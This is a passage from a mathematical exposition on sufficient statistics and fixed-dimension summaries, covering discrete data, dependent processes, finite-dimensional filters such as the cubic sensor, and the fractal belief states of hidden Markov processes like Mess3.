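Allowing uncountably many parameter values also creates a technical problem, which is why the theorem requires continuous densities. Changing a density at one point changes no probabilities, but it can change which samples have proportional likelihoods. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) gives an example with n normal observations with unknown mean θ. For each θ, the joint density is set to zero at a single sample, and these samples are chosen so that every possible sample is used for some θ. The distributions don't change, and the sum is still sufficient. But no two different samples now have proportional likelihoods, so the usual test would wrongly identify the whole sample as the minimal sufficient statistic. Requiring continuous densities rules out such changes. Cavalcante and Patriota prove that,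 for a statistic already known to be sufficient, the test is safe if it compares likelihoods over only a countable set of parameter values.

### Data from a finite vocabulary

Independent draws from a list of k symbols always have a summary of fixed dimension. If symbol j has probability pⱼ(θ) and occurs nⱼ times, the probability of the sample is

p₁(θ)ⁿ¹ p₂(θ)ⁿ² ⋯ pₖ(θ)ⁿᵏ,

where the exponents are the counts n₁, …, nₖ. The counts are sufficient, however complicated the dependence on θ. They add up to n, so k − 1 of them are enough if n is known. When all the probabilities are positive, the family is exponential with at most k − 1 components. If some are zero for some θ, the family may not be exponential, but the counts are still sufficient.

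In this setting, an unlabelled mixture still has a sufficient statistic of fixed dimension. Suppose someone throws one of two dice each time, a fair one and one that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. Only the probability of choosing the loaded die is unknown. The ratio of the two dice's probabilities is the same for every face except six, so the number of sixes is sufficient. For any other pair of dice, at most five counts are enough.

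For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the dimension is fixed at 99,999, but the list of counts is shorter than the list of tokens only if the sample contains at least 100,000 tokens. The counts are sufficient only because the draws are independent, which the tokens of a text are not.

The theorem's continuity condition also rules nothing out here. A function is continuous if sufficiently small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Strings of tokens cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, since two different strings of the same length differ by at least one whole token. Every function of a string is therefore continuous, including the one that packs its tokens into the digits of a single number.

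This packing has a simple update rule. The symbols are numbered from 0 to k − 1, z starts at 0, and each new symbol x changes z to (x + z)/k. In base k, this moves the old digits one place to the right and writes x in front of them. One real coordinate then holds the entire string in order, however long it grows, provided that the observer knows its length. The theorem can't rule out this summary, but finite precision limits how long a string it can hold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 16.6 bits, so a 64-bit number has room for three.

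Newer lower bounds on memory can have the same limitation. *Prediction Is Not a Sufficient Memory State* (Alvarez, 2026) uses continuity and invariance of domain to determine how many coordinates a learning algorithm must store to keep updating exactly. Alvarez notes that discrete domains need a separate analysis, and therefore drops continuity for one regression problem and asks how much error is unavoidable with a given number of bits of memory.

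### What replaces continuity for discrete data

Hipp's condition does not help with tokens either, because every function satisfies a local bound on its rate of change when every point is isolated. His theorem and Brown's 1964 version apply to real-valued observations that have densities.

For countable sets of outcomes, Denny asked which samples a sufficient statistic has to tell apart, rather than what dimension it must have. By his 1972 theorem, if a family is not exponential, there is an infinite set of outcomes on which a sufficient statistic can discard only the order of the observations.

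The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, shows the difference. If its mean is unknown, the sum of the observations is sufficient. Now suppose each observation has an unknown probability w of coming from a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and otherwise comes from one with mean 1. The ratio of the first density to the second at an observation x is 2ˣ/e, which is different for every x. The minimal sufficient statistic is the sorted list of these ratios, so a statistician has to keep track of how often each value occurred. No fixed list of counts is enough, because an observation can be any non-negative integer.

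A discrete exponential family may also allow no reduction of the data beyond discarding their order, so the converse is not true. Suppose each observation is a prime number q, with probability proportional to q^(−θ), where θ is unknown and greater than 1. This is an exponential family with one component, T(q) = log q, and its minimal sufficient statistic is a single number, the sum of the logarithms. That sum determines the product of the observed primes. Since every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, the product determines the sample except for its order.

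Algebraic structure can also replace continuity. Lauritzen (1974), in *General Exponential Models for Discrete Observations*, generalised exponential families using the algebraic structure of the sufficient statistics, which depends on how summaries combine. For example, the counts from two samples of tokens can be added in either order. Probabilities of independent samples multiply, so the natural counterpart of an exponential is a function that turns this addition into multiplication.

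The structures that Lauritzen calls commutative semigroups also satisfy a cancellation law: if a + x = a + y, then x = y. Adding counts satisfies this law, but taking the maximum, as for the uniform family, does not, because the maximum of 5 and 2 is the same as the maximum of 5 and 3. Packing a string into digits is not commutative, since joining two strings in the opposite order gives a different number. The product of primes is commutative and satisfies the cancellation law, so these algebraic conditions put no limit on how much a single number can store.

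### Counting summaries in bits

If one coordinate can hold any amount of discrete data, a more informative measure is how many different values the summary can take. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the memory it needs, in bits. Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, make this count for n independent draws from k symbols. The possible lists of counts number

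(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!),

which grows like nᵏ⁻¹ when k is fixed. Storing the counts exactly therefore takes (k − 1) log₂ n bits plus a constant. There are kⁿ strings, so storing the whole string takes n log₂ k bits. The table compares these for a million draws.

| What the summary contains | Real coordinates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads, for a coin | 1 | 20 |
| Every toss in order, packed into one number | 1 | 1,000,000 |
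| Counts of all tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 99,999 | about 483,000 |
| Every token in order, packed into one number | 1 | about 16.6 million |

For the large vocabulary, (k − 1) log₂ n alone would give about 2 million bits. The "constant" depends on k and is a large negative number here, because most tokens occur only a few times and their counts take few bits to store.

Denny's theorem also looks different in these terms. For samples of 1,000 Poisson observations with unknown mean and all values between 0 and 9, the sufficient sum has 9,001 possible values, which takes about 13 bits. For the mixture of two Poisson distributions, the summary has to distinguish every possible list of how many times each value occurs, which takes about 71 bits. If more values are allowed, the number of possible lists grows as a higher power of n, while the number of possible sums still grows in proportion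 to n.

With identical independent draws from a finite vocabulary, the number of possible summaries grows no faster than a power of n. When the order matters, it can grow exponentially, even if the draws are independent and one coordinate is sufficient. Suppose n different coins are tossed, and the log-odds of heads for coin i are θ/2ⁱ. If xᵢ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the sufficient statistic is the sum of the terms xᵢ/2ⁱ. Its binary digits record every toss, so it has 2ⁿ possible values and takes n bits to store. For large n, most of those bits carry almost no information about θ, because the thirtieth coin is already practically fair for any moderate value of θ.

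Exact sufficiency can thus require a statistician to store details that hardly affect any conclusion. Hayashi and Tan show that, for identically distributed draws, giving up exactness halves the leading term in the number of bits stored, from (k − 1) log₂ n to ½(k − 1) log₂ n. This works because n draws determine a probability only to within about 1/√n. Recording the observed frequencies on a grid with spacing proportional to 1/√n takes about √n grid points for each free count, where exact storage takes about n. For a million coin tosses, the leading term falls from about 20 bits to 10. The distribution of samples reconstructed from the stored value approaches the true one as n grows and the grid becomes finer relative to 1/√n. Hayashi and Tan also prove that no method can cut the leading term by more than half, even if it tolerates a fixed error.

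Their result covers smooth families, exponential or not, with d parameters in a bounded range, and the leading term is then ½d log₂ n. The Cauchy family meets the conditions if its centre is known to lie in a bounded interval. An exact continuous summary of a million Cauchy observations has a million real coordinates, but an approximate one needs only about 10 bits plus a term that grows more slowly than log n.

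## Dependent observations and filters of fixed dimension

The theorem assumes independent observations, but the elements of a sequence usually depend on one another. For such sequences, whether a fixed number of coordinates is enough depends largely on which parameters the observer already knows. An observer who knows every parameter only has to track the current state of the process. If a parameter is unknown, the observer must also keep the evidence about it, which can take far more memory.

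### Markov chains and autoregressions

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Symbol j follows symbol i with unknown probability p(j|i). If j follows i nᵢⱼ times in a sequence x₁, …, xₙ, the probability of the sequence is p(x₁) times the product, over all pairs i and j, of each p(j|i) raised to the power nᵢⱼ. By the factorisation criterion, the first symbol and the transition counts nᵢⱼ are sufficient.

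For example, 001011 and 011001 both start with 0 and contain the pairs 00, 10 and 11 once and 01 twice, so they are equally probable in every Markov chain. The sequence 000111 also has three zeros and three ones, but its transition counts differ, so its probability is generally different. Predicting the next symbol also requires the last symbol, which the first symbol and the transition counts determine. In the first two sequences, the chain started at 0, moved from 0 to 1 twice and moved back only once, so it ended at 1.

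Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved a kind of converse. Suppose a process keeps returning to its starting state, and any two sequences with the same first state and the same transition counts are equally probable. Then the process is a mixture of Markov chains, as if its transition probabilities had been drawn at random before the process began.

With k symbols there are k² transition counts, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs ten billion. The dimension is fixed, but this tells us little about the theorem, since continuity excludes nothing when the data are discrete. A real-valued process is a better test. In a first-order autoregression, xₜ = βxₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where the eₜ are independent normal shocks with mean zero and variance σ². If the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time, the exponent of the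 joint density is

−(S − 2βP + β²Q)/(2σ²).

Here S is the sum of the squares of all the observations, P is the sum of the products of neighbouring observations, and Q is S without the squares of the first and last observations. These three numbers are sufficient for β and σ at any sample size. An observer who updates them as data arrive must also store the latest observation to compute the next product.

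Arató (1961), in *Sufficient Statistics of Stationary Gaussian Processes*, proved that one class of these processes has (p + 1)(p + 2)/2 sufficient statistics. This is the number for an autoregression in which each observation depends on the previous p, and p = 1 gives the three sums above. Arató also gave an example showing that, in general, the number grows with the sample size.

### A moving average

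The first-order moving average is such a process. It is

xₜ = eₜ + θeₜ₋₁,

where the shocks are independent standard normal variables and θ lies between −1 and 1. Each shock affects two consecutive observations, and observations more than one step apart are independent.

Suppose first that θ is known. The next observation is eₜ₊₁ + θeₜ, and no later observation involves any shock before eₜ. The observer therefore needs only a belief about eₜ. This belief is a normal distribution, whose mean mₜ and variance vₜ follow the rules

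mₜ = (xₜ − θmₜ₋₁)/(1 + θ²vₜ₋₁),

vₜ = θ²vₜ₋₁/(1 + θ²vₜ₋₁),

starting from m₀ = 0 and v₀ = 1. This is a case of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking linear systems with Gaussian noise. The prediction for the next observation has mean θmₜ and variance 1 + θ²vₜ. Since vₜ doesn't depend on the data, the single number mₜ holds everything in the past that is useful for prediction.

If θ = 0.8 and the first two observations are 1 and 0, then m₁ is about 0.61 and the predicted value of x₂ is 0.49. The actual value is lower, which suggests a negative shock, so m₂ is about −0.39. The prediction for x₃ then has mean −0.31 and variance 1.13, which makes −1 about 1.7 times as probable as 1.

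If θ is unknown, the observer can't run this filter, because each value of θ gives a different m. To find out what the observer has to keep, we need the likelihood. The covariance matrix of n observations has 1 + θ² on the diagonal, θ in the positions next to the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. It is therefore

V = (1 + θ²)I + θL,

where I is the identity matrix and L has ones next to the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvectors of L, the vectors that L only rescales, are also eigenvectors of V for every θ.

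These eigenvectors are sine waves. The identity

sin((t − 1)ω) + sin((t + 1)ω) = 2 cos(ω) sin(tω)

means that L multiplies a vector with entries sin(tω) by 2 cos(ω), as long as the sine is zero just beyond both ends of the sample, at t = 0 and t = n + 1. This holds for ω = πs/(n + 1), with s = 1, …, n. Xu, Li and Taniguchi (2022), in *Comparison Between the Exact Likelihood and Whittle Likelihood for Moving Average Processes*, use this diagonalisation, which they credit to Anderson, to write the exact log-likelihood as

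−½ Σₛ [log λₛ(θ) + ξₛ²/λₛ(θ) + log 2π],

where

λₛ(θ) = 1 + θ² + 2θ cos(πs/(n + 1)),

ξₛ = √(2/(n + 1)) Σₜ xₜ sin(πts/(n + 1)).

Each ξₛ is the projection of the data on one sine wave, and the likelihood depends on the data only through the n squares ξₛ². These squares cannot be reduced to a shorter list. If we allow complex values of θ, 1/λₛ(θ) becomes infinite at two points on the unit circle, and these points are different for each s. The infinities therefore cannot cancel, and a linear combination of these functions is constant in θ only if all its coefficients are zero. So if two samples have proportional likelihoods, all n of their squared projections must agree.

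The minimal sufficient statistic is thus the list of n squares, which discards only the signs of the projections. The squares determine the whole sample on the open region where every projection is positive. By the argument used for the Cauchy family, every continuous sufficient statistic then needs n coordinates, even if θ is known to lie in some narrow interval.

The samples (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) show how the moving average differs from the autoregression. They have the same values of S, P and Q, so they are equally probable under every first-order autoregression, because after a zero an autoregression is as likely to go up as down. Under the moving average they are equally probable when θ = 0, but when θ = 0.8 the second is 1.7 times as probable as the first, as the filter's prediction implied.

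The moving average is one of many such cases. In *Structure of stationary finite observation records of discrete-time stochastic linear systems*, Dickinson (1983) showed that among all stationary Gaussian autoregressive moving-average processes, only the pure autoregressions have sufficient statistics with fewer dimensions than there are observations.

Approximating the likelihood can make estimates better or worse, depending on the parameter θ. Xu and colleagues compare the exact likelihood with Whittle's approximation, which replaces the squared projections with the periodogram, a measure of how strongly each frequency is present in the data. For 50 observations the periodogram has only 26 distinct values, because it is symmetric. In 500 simulations with θ = 0.5, the approximation did slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.020 compared with 0.022 for the exact likelihood. With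 θ = 0.95 it did much worse, with an error of 0.019 compared with 0.004.

### Wentworth's theorem for sparse graphs

The autoregression and the moving average are both Gaussian, so we can write out their likelihoods. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked what a short summary implies about dependent data in general. His post *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* starts with observations that are independent but may each have a different distribution, such as the results of many different experiments on one physical constant.

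Let φᵢ(xᵢ, θ) be the log-likelihood ratio for observation i, comparing θ with a fixed reference value. If a summary G(x) of D real numbers is sufficient, it determines the total:

φ₁(x₁, θ) + … + φₙ(xₙ, θ) = F(G(x), θ).

A companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*, works out what this equation requires. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives φᵢ′(xᵢ, θ) on the left, which we can treat as a column with one entry for each θ. By the chain rule, each of these columns is a linear combination of the same D columns, the derivatives of F with respect to the coordinates of G. So at any sample, at most D of the n columns are linearly independent.

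Now choose a sample at which the number of independent columns is as large as possible, and let B be the set of variables that a largest independent set of columns belongs to. Hold the variables in B fixed and vary the others. The columns for B stay the same, because each depends only on its own variable. All the other columns have to stay within their span, since otherwise the number of independent columns would exceed its maximum. Integrating those columns gives

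p(x|θ) = [product of pᵢ(xᵢ|θ) for i in B] × h(x) exp(η(θ)·Σgᵢ(xᵢ) − A(θ)),

where the sum covers the variables outside B and has at most D components. All but at most D of the variables therefore have the exponential form.

Exceptions do exist. Suppose 999 normal observations with known variance and one Cauchy observation all have the same unknown centre. Two numbers, the Cauchy observation and the sum of the normal observations, are sufficient even though the Cauchy distribution doesn't have the exponential form.

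The argument leaves a gap in the other direction. A distribution of this form can have D exceptional variables, which the observer must store individually, as well as a sum with D components. A summary of dimension D implies the form, but the form guarantees only a summary of dimension 2D. In the companion post, Wentworth states that for independent observations the exceptions and the components of the sum can be limited to D altogether, which closes the gap, but he leaves out the proof. (One can get it from Rado's theorem of 1942, which concerns choosing linearly independent vectors, one from each of several sets.)

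Extending the theorem to dependent observations requires a causal graph, in which arrows run into each variable from its parents, the variables that directly affect it. The joint density is a product of factors p(xᵢ|parents of xᵢ, θ), so the column for a variable also depends on its neighbours, which are its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Keeping the columns for B fixed therefore means holding these neighbours fixed too, and the argument does not cover any factor that contains a fixed variable. The exceptions can include up to D variables, their neighbours, and the neighbours' children. For a graph wired like a circuit of logic gates, where each gate has two inputs and its output feeds two gates, Wentworth puts the number of exceptions below 36D.

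This conclusion is strong when n is much larger than D and the graph of the observed variables is sparse. The moving average has a sparse graph if the graph includes the shocks, but the observer never sees them. In the graph of the observations alone, every variable is a neighbour of every other, because each observation depends on all those before it. The exceptions can then include the whole sequence, so the theorem excludes nothing.

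If the independent observations are identically distributed and n is greater than D, the exceptions disappear, because at least one observation has the exponential form and the others have the same distribution. This result needs only one sample size. Wentworth describes it as stronger than the original theorem for that reason, but Koopman's version also needed only one.

Readers of the post noticed that it left out two conditions of the original theorem. The first is that the range of the data must not vary with the parameter, and Wentworth agreed. The second is a regularity condition on the summary. Wentworth replied that he had assumed differentiability, which he states only in the companion post. Differentiability is a stronger condition than the continuity that Dudley's version requires of the statistic.

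Wentworth wanted to use the theorem in a theory of abstraction. By abstractions he means the small summaries of a complicated system that matter for predicting distant parts of it, and he expected most of them to have roughly the exponential form. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out a formal proof of the generalised theorem, with some regularity conditions still to clarify, and extended it to undirected graphs. They were more critical of applying the theorem to abstractions. This application requires the summary to have few dimensions, which none of the programme's theorems establish. It also requires the system to still have a sparse graph once the summary is given, and Wentworth told them that his proof of this was wrong. He gave an 80% chance that the whole statement about abstractions was false.

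Wentworth also expects the theorem to hold approximately when its assumptions hold only approximately, because the argument uses only smooth operations, but he doesn't prove a bound on the error. *Natural Latents* (2025), a later paper in the same programme, has results that tolerate approximation. They concern latent variables that make different parts of the data independent of each other, and they don't require the exponential form.

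### Continuous hidden states

We can treat an unknown parameter as a hidden state that never changes. The moving average with unknown θ then has a hidden state of two real numbers, eₜ and θ, but an exact belief about them requires more and more coordinates as data accumulate. When the hidden state is continuous, the belief is a density, and in general no finite list of numbers describes a density.

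Runggaldier and Spizzichino (2001), in *Sufficient conditions for finite dimensionality of filters in discrete time*, write the update as a version of Bayes' rule. If the hidden state moves from z to z′ and then produces the observation y, the new belief is

b′(z′) ∝ f(y|z′) ∫ p(z′|z) b(z) dz.

The integral spreads out the old belief to allow for the state's movement, and the factor f(y|z′) reweights the result by the likelihood of the observation under each state. A finite-dimensional filter exists if both operations keep the belief within a family of densities with a fixed number of parameters.

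This works for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Suppose z′ is Cz plus normal noise of variance σ², and y is z′ plus normal noise of variance 1. If the belief about z is normal with mean m and variance v, then the belief about z′ before observing y is normal with mean Cm and variance C²v + σ². Observing y multiplies this density by the exponential of a quadratic function of z′. A normal density is also the exponential of a quadratic, so the product is normal after rescaling.

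The structure is easier to see if the observer stores r = 1/v and w = m/v. The update is then

r′ = r/(C² + σ²r) + 1,

w′ = Cw/(C² + σ²r) + y.

If the state never moves, C = 1 and σ = 0, so r increases by one at each step and w increases by y. Then r and w are the count and the running sum that suffice for estimating a normal mean. When the state moves, the filter rescales the old totals before adding the new observation.

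Ferrante (1991), in *On Finite Dimensional Filtering In Discrete-time*, proved that, under regularity assumptions, a finite-dimensional filter can exist only if its update is the sum of a term that depends on the stored numbers and a term that depends on the new observation. Sawitzki (1981) and Ferrante and Runggaldier (1990) had already found the counterpart of the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem. As Runggaldier and Spizzichino summarise it, under regularity assumptions, a discrete-time system has a finite-dimensional filter only if the densities f(y|z) form an exponential family with the hidden state z as the parameter. The beliefs then form an exponential family as well.

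The movement also has to keep the beliefs in the family, so that condition alone isn't sufficient. Runggaldier and Spizzichino therefore choose an exponential family for the observations and a rule for updating the stored numbers, then look for a law of motion for the hidden state that makes this rule exact. In one example, y has density z exp(−zy), and the belief about z is proportional to zᵃ exp(−cz). At each step a doubles, and c changes to √(2c) + y. This nonlinear update is exact with two coordinates, but it requires a rather contrived law of motion that changes from step to step. For hidden states that move without randomness, *Exact finite-dimensional filters via systems realization* (1985) gives necessary and sufficient conditions.

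### The cubic sensor

The best-known example without a finite-dimensional filter looks almost as simple as the linear system. A hidden position z moves by Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, and a sensor measures z³ with noise. The accumulated reading y satisfies

dy = z³dt + dv,

where v is a second, independent Brownian motion. If z stood still, the belief after time t would be the prior density times exp(z³y − ½z⁶t), up to rescaling. Two numbers, y and t, would then be enough, so measuring the cube is not in itself the obstacle.

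The difficulty comes from combining the measurement with the movement. Let q be the logarithm of the belief before rescaling, and let h(z) be the quantity that the sensor measures. For a smooth observation path, q changes at the rate

½q″ + ½(q′)² − ½h² + h·dy/dt,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to z. The first two terms come from the movement, and the last two from the observations. If h(z) = z and q is quadratic, every term is at most quadratic, so q remains quadratic and a few coefficients describe it. If h(z) = z³, the term h² has degree 6. Once q has degree 6, (q′)² has degree 10, and after that 18, so new coefficients keep appearing. This is not yet a proof, because a filter could store something other than polynomial coefficients.

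Hazewinkel, Marcus and Sussmann (1983), in *Non existence of finite-dimensional filters for conditional statistics of the cubic sensor problem*, define a filter as a system with a fixed number of coordinates that changes smoothly in response to y and has a smooth output. They prove that no such filter can compute the expected value of g(z) given the observations if g is not constant and doesn't grow too fast. So no such filter can compute the whole belief, or even its mean. Sussmann (1981) had sketched part of the argument in *Rigorous Results on the Cubic Sensor Problem*.

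The proof compares two ways of processing the same observations. In the exact equation for the belief, two operators act on the density:

L₀ = ½ d²/dz² − ½z⁶ and L₁ = z³.

L₀ describes how the belief changes with time, and L₁ describes how it responds to y. The order in which they act matters, and their commutator, L₀L₁ − L₁L₀, is the difference between the two orders. Taking the commutator of this result with L₀ and L₁, and repeating the step with each new result, can produce further operators. L₀, L₁ and all the operators produced this way, together with their linear combinations, form a Lie algebra.

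For a linear sensor, z replaces z³ and z² replaces z⁶, and the process stops with four independent operators: L₀, z, d/dz and the constant 1. For the cubic sensor, the process never stops and generates every differential operator in z with polynomial coefficients.

The state of a finite-dimensional filter would also change with time and with y. A smooth vector field would describe each response by giving a direction of change at every point of the state space. Hazewinkel and colleagues prove that an exact filter would require a commutator-preserving map from the operators to such vector fields. But the only such map from this infinite collection of operators to the smooth vector fields on a finite-dimensional space sends every operator to zero, so g has to be constant.

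The result requires smoothness, much as the theorem for independent samples requires continuity. It also concerns only exact filters, as Hazewinkel and colleagues stress. They consider a sensor that measures z + εz³. Essentially the same proof shows that no finite-dimensional filter exists for any nonzero ε. But when ε is small, the ordinary Kalman filter for ε = 0, which stores only a mean and a variance, should still give a reasonable approximation.

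## Infinite and fractal sets of belief states in a space of few dimensions

When the model's probabilities are known, the belief over its m hidden states always has m − 1 free coordinates, but it can take infinitely many values, just as a temperature is a single number that can. An infinite set of predictive states therefore doesn't by itself show that prediction needs a growing memory.

### Infinitely many states on a line

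The simple nonunifilar source is an example with only two hidden states, A and B. From A, the process emits 1 and either stays in A or moves to B, with probability 1/2 each. From B, it either emits 1 and stays, or emits 0 and returns to A, again with probability 1/2 each. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) study this process in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*. A model is unifilar if the current hidden state and the next symbol determine the next hidden state. Unlike Zero-One-Random, this source isn't unifilar, because a 1 emitted from A doesn't reveal whether the process stayed there.

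After a 0, the observer knows that the process is in A. If n ones follow, either the process is still in A or it moved to B at one of the n steps. Each of these n + 1 possibilities has probability 1/2ⁿ, and in n of them the process is in B. The observer's belief in B is therefore n/(n + 1), and the chance that the next symbol is 0 is half of that, n/(2(n + 1)). For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this chance is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, and it approaches 1/2 as n grows. This chance is different for every n, so the process has infinitely many predictive states.

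All of them lie on a line, because a single number b, the belief in B, determines the prediction. The update is also simple:

b′ = 1/(2 − b) after a 1, and b′ = 0 after a 0.

An observer who has seen nothing starts with b = 1/2. The string 01 returns the observer to this belief, whatever came before, so the start adds no further states. Grassberger (2024), in *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield, and on the basic structure*, calls such strings resetting strings and found them in 108 of 256 simple models.

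The number of states matters for a predictor that has a list of separate states and a fixed rule for moving between them, though a program with one real variable doesn't need such a list. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) notes that any unifilar model of this source needs infinitely many states. It fits models with one to five states to data from the source, so none of them can be exactly right.

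Most of the infinitely many states are also rare. In the long run, the fraction of time in which the observer has seen exactly n ones since the last 0 is (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺². The count is ten or more only about 0.6% of the time. The states for large n are almost identical. The probability of a 0 after 1,000 ones differs from the probability after 1,001 ones by about one in two million.

### A claim about every architecture

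A participant in an online forum claimed that a two-state hidden Markov model can produce output whose optimal predictor needs infinitely many states, under every model of computation and in every architecture. If so, no neural network of fixed size could predict this output exactly.

Another participant objected that the optimal predictor is simple, because it only has to apply Bayes' rule to the current hidden state after each observation, which takes a fixed number of operations. The first participant agreed and withdrew the claim, but maintained that the smallest optimal predictor is infinite if it has to be a hidden Markov model of the kind described above, with one state for each distinct prediction. Any other exact predictor must then be able to take infinitely many internal values, but the participant considered this a weak requirement. They added that a transformer should be able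 to learn the belief updates for the simple nonunifilar source, and that one can even work out the solution by hand.

The correction is right about dimension, because one real coordinate has infinitely many values and the update rule above uses only one coordinate. A physical computer stores that coordinate with finitely many digits, so it eventually rounds different beliefs to the same number. A wider vector would also have limited precision.

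### The Mess3 fractal

In the simple nonunifilar source, the belief state after a 0 does not depend on any earlier symbols. The process called Mess3 has no symbol that resets the belief state this way, and its belief states form a much more complicated set.

Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols (a, b and c), one for each state. With the settings Shai and colleagues used, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

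The belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each state. To update it, the observer first allows for a possible change of state by replacing each probability bᵢ with 0.85bᵢ + 0.05, which shrinks the triangle towards its centre. Then, if the symbol is a, the observer multiplies the first probability by 0.85 and the other two by 0.075, and rescales all three to sum to 1. This moves the belief towards the first corner.

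Before any observations, the belief is at the centre. After observing a, it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If b follows, it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If b comes first and then a, it is about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The order matters because the hidden state may have moved between observations, so recent symbols count for more.

Each symbol therefore maps the whole triangle to a smaller triangle near one corner. After one symbol, the belief lies in one of three small triangles, and the symbol determines which. After two symbols it lies in one of nine smaller triangles, after three in one of 27, and so on. The first three triangles overlap a little but leave a hole in the middle, because after any symbol the belief in that symbol's state is at least 0.37. Smaller copies of the hole appear inside the smaller triangles. Repeating the maps forever gives a fractal, a set with similar detail at every scale.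 Shai and colleagues chose Mess3 because this shape is a demanding target to look for inside a trained transformer.

An iterated function system is a finite collection of maps, one of which is chosen at random at each step. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) shows that belief updates of this kind form an iterated function system. The rule z′ = (x + z)/k, which packs a string into the digits of one number, also forms one, with k maps on a line. A Mess3 belief, like that packed number, can retain some information about every symbol so far, because each of its three maps is one-to-one.

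These traces fade as more symbols arrive. We can measure the distance between two beliefs by the largest difference between their log-odds for any pair of hidden states. Seeing a symbol adds the same amounts to both sets of log-odds, so it leaves the distance unchanged. The movement step reduces the distance to at most 17/19 of its previous value, by a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff on matrices with positive entries. If two observers start with different beliefs and then see the same 50 symbols, less than 1/250 of the initial distance remains. The packed number also moves old symbols into less and less significant digits, but those digits may be useless for prediction. In Mess3, the beliefs get closer because old symbols have less and less influence on the future.

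*Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) illustrates the difference between the number of states and the number of dimensions. It reconstructs the predictive states of Mess3 from data alone, without using the known matrices. There are infinitely many states, but the method finds only two components, which are equally significant.

### Countable or uncountable?

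Many papers say that a process like Mess3 has uncountably many predictive states. Grassberger objects that the number is always countable. An observer who started at a definite time has seen a finite string, and the finite strings over a finite alphabet can be listed. Each string leads to one belief, so the beliefs are countable too.

The disagreement comes from different definitions. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, define predictive states as classes of infinite pasts. The probability of a future given an infinite past is the limit of its probability given the last t symbols, as t grows. This definition allows uncountably many states. Grassberger accepts that the closure, which adds all limit points, is often uncountable, and compares it to the real numbers as the closure of the rational numbers. He regards infinite pasts as useless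 for actual forecasting because nobody can record one.

For the simple nonunifilar source, the definitions give nearly the same classes. Almost every infinite past contains a 0, so each class again corresponds to the number of ones since the last 0. The only limit point is b = 1, the belief after an endless run of ones. For Mess3, infinite pasts add uncountably many points.

A set of belief states can be infinite or fractal without needing more coordinates. If the set lies in a triangle, so do its limit points, and two numbers describe each point.

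### What fractal dimension measures

A set has box-counting dimension D, a type of fractal dimension, if the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover it grows like 1/εᴰ as ε shrinks. This dimension is 1 for a line segment and 2 for a filled square.

The Sierpinski triangle consists of three copies of itself, each half the size. Halving ε triples the number of boxes, so D = log 3/log 2, or about 1.58. This calculation doesn't apply to the Mess3 maps, because they shrink different parts of the triangle by different amounts and the three smaller triangles they produce overlap.

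The fractal dimension D of a set can't exceed the number of coordinates. About 1/ε² boxes of side ε cover a square of side 1, so covering a subset of the square takes no more than that. Beliefs over m hidden states have m − 1 free coordinates, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the fractal dimension of a set of them is at most m − 1. For Mess3, which has three hidden states, the limit is 2.

A set with D = 1.5 needs about 32,000 boxes of side 1/1,000 to cover it, while a filled square needs a million. The fractal dimension therefore describes how quickly the number of distinguishable beliefs grows as precision improves. The number of coordinates an observer stores is a separate quantity and must be a whole number.

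Different definitions of fractal dimension can give different values for the same set. In the simple nonunifilar source, the beliefs n/(n + 1) get closer together as they approach 1. If they are covered with boxes of width ε, only about the first 1/√ε beliefs are more than ε apart, and each of those needs its own box. The rest lie within about √ε of 1, so about 1/√ε more boxes cover them. The total grows like (1/ε)^(1/2), so the box-counting dimension is 1/2. The Hausdorff dimension, which allows boxes of different sizes in the same covering, is 0 for every countable set. Grassberger reports the same pattern in a family of models he studied with Zambella in 1988. The Hausdorff dimension, weighted by how often each belief occurs, was zero in all of them, but the box-counting dimension was often positive.

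Grassberger also disputes many published dimensions of belief sets. Jurgens and Crutchfield computed them with theorems about iterated function systems whose pieces do not overlap. He argues that they confused the overlap of the sets with the overlap of their closures. He adds that the maps cannot be chosen as freely as in an ordinary iterated function system, because the process may forbid some sequences. In the simple nonunifilar source, for instance, a 0 can never follow a 0.

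One of Grassberger's examples is a process with three symbols, for which Jurgens and Crutchfield calculated that an optimal predictor can discard about 0.45 bits of information about the past per step. Grassberger computed the forecasts directly and, to within his numerical precision, found no two histories with the same forecast. He concluded that the predictor can discard nothing. This is a serious correction to Jurgens and Crutchfield's results, but it doesn't affect the bound of m − 1.

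### Processes that no finite hidden Markov model generates

The belief formula works because multiplying matrices gives the probability of any string. The entries of those matrices don't have to be probabilities. A generalised hidden Markov model has a starting row vector η of d real numbers, a d × d matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for each symbol x, and a fixed column vector **r**. The probability of a string x₁…xₙ is

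η T⁽ˣ¹⁾ ⋯ T⁽ˣⁿ⁾ **r**.

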